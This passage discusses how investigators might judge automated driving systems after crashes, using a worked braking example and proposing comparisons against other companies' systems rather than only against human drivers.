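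If investigators compare an ADS only with human drivers, they may excuse a slow system because people are slower. For example, if a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of an ADS travelling at 25 mph, and the ADS responds in 1 second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it hits the pedestrian at about 24 mph. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to respond hits the pedestrian at 25 mph without braking, so the ADS passes the comparison. But an ADS that responded in half a second would have hit the pedestrian at about 13 mph.

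An automated vehicle can also fail where people almost never would. Replaying the San Francisco crash with human drivers could have confirmed that the dragging was abnormal, but investigators would still need the software's logs to find out why the software did it.

The closest equivalent of another pilot may be another ADS. Investigators could ask other companies to run their systems through the reconstruction, as Bauranov's proposed orders would allow. They would have to recreate what each system's sensors would have detected, which is harder than showing a person a picture of the street. There are also so few companies that the results would be a handful of comparisons rather than a distribution like the one 40 drivers provide.

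Blaming a company for every crash that a better system could have avoided would be too harsh, because the standard would rise with each new sensor. But if the company's system hits a pedestrian and another system stops easily, the company's engineers should find out why, even if all 40 human drivers also hit the pedestrian.
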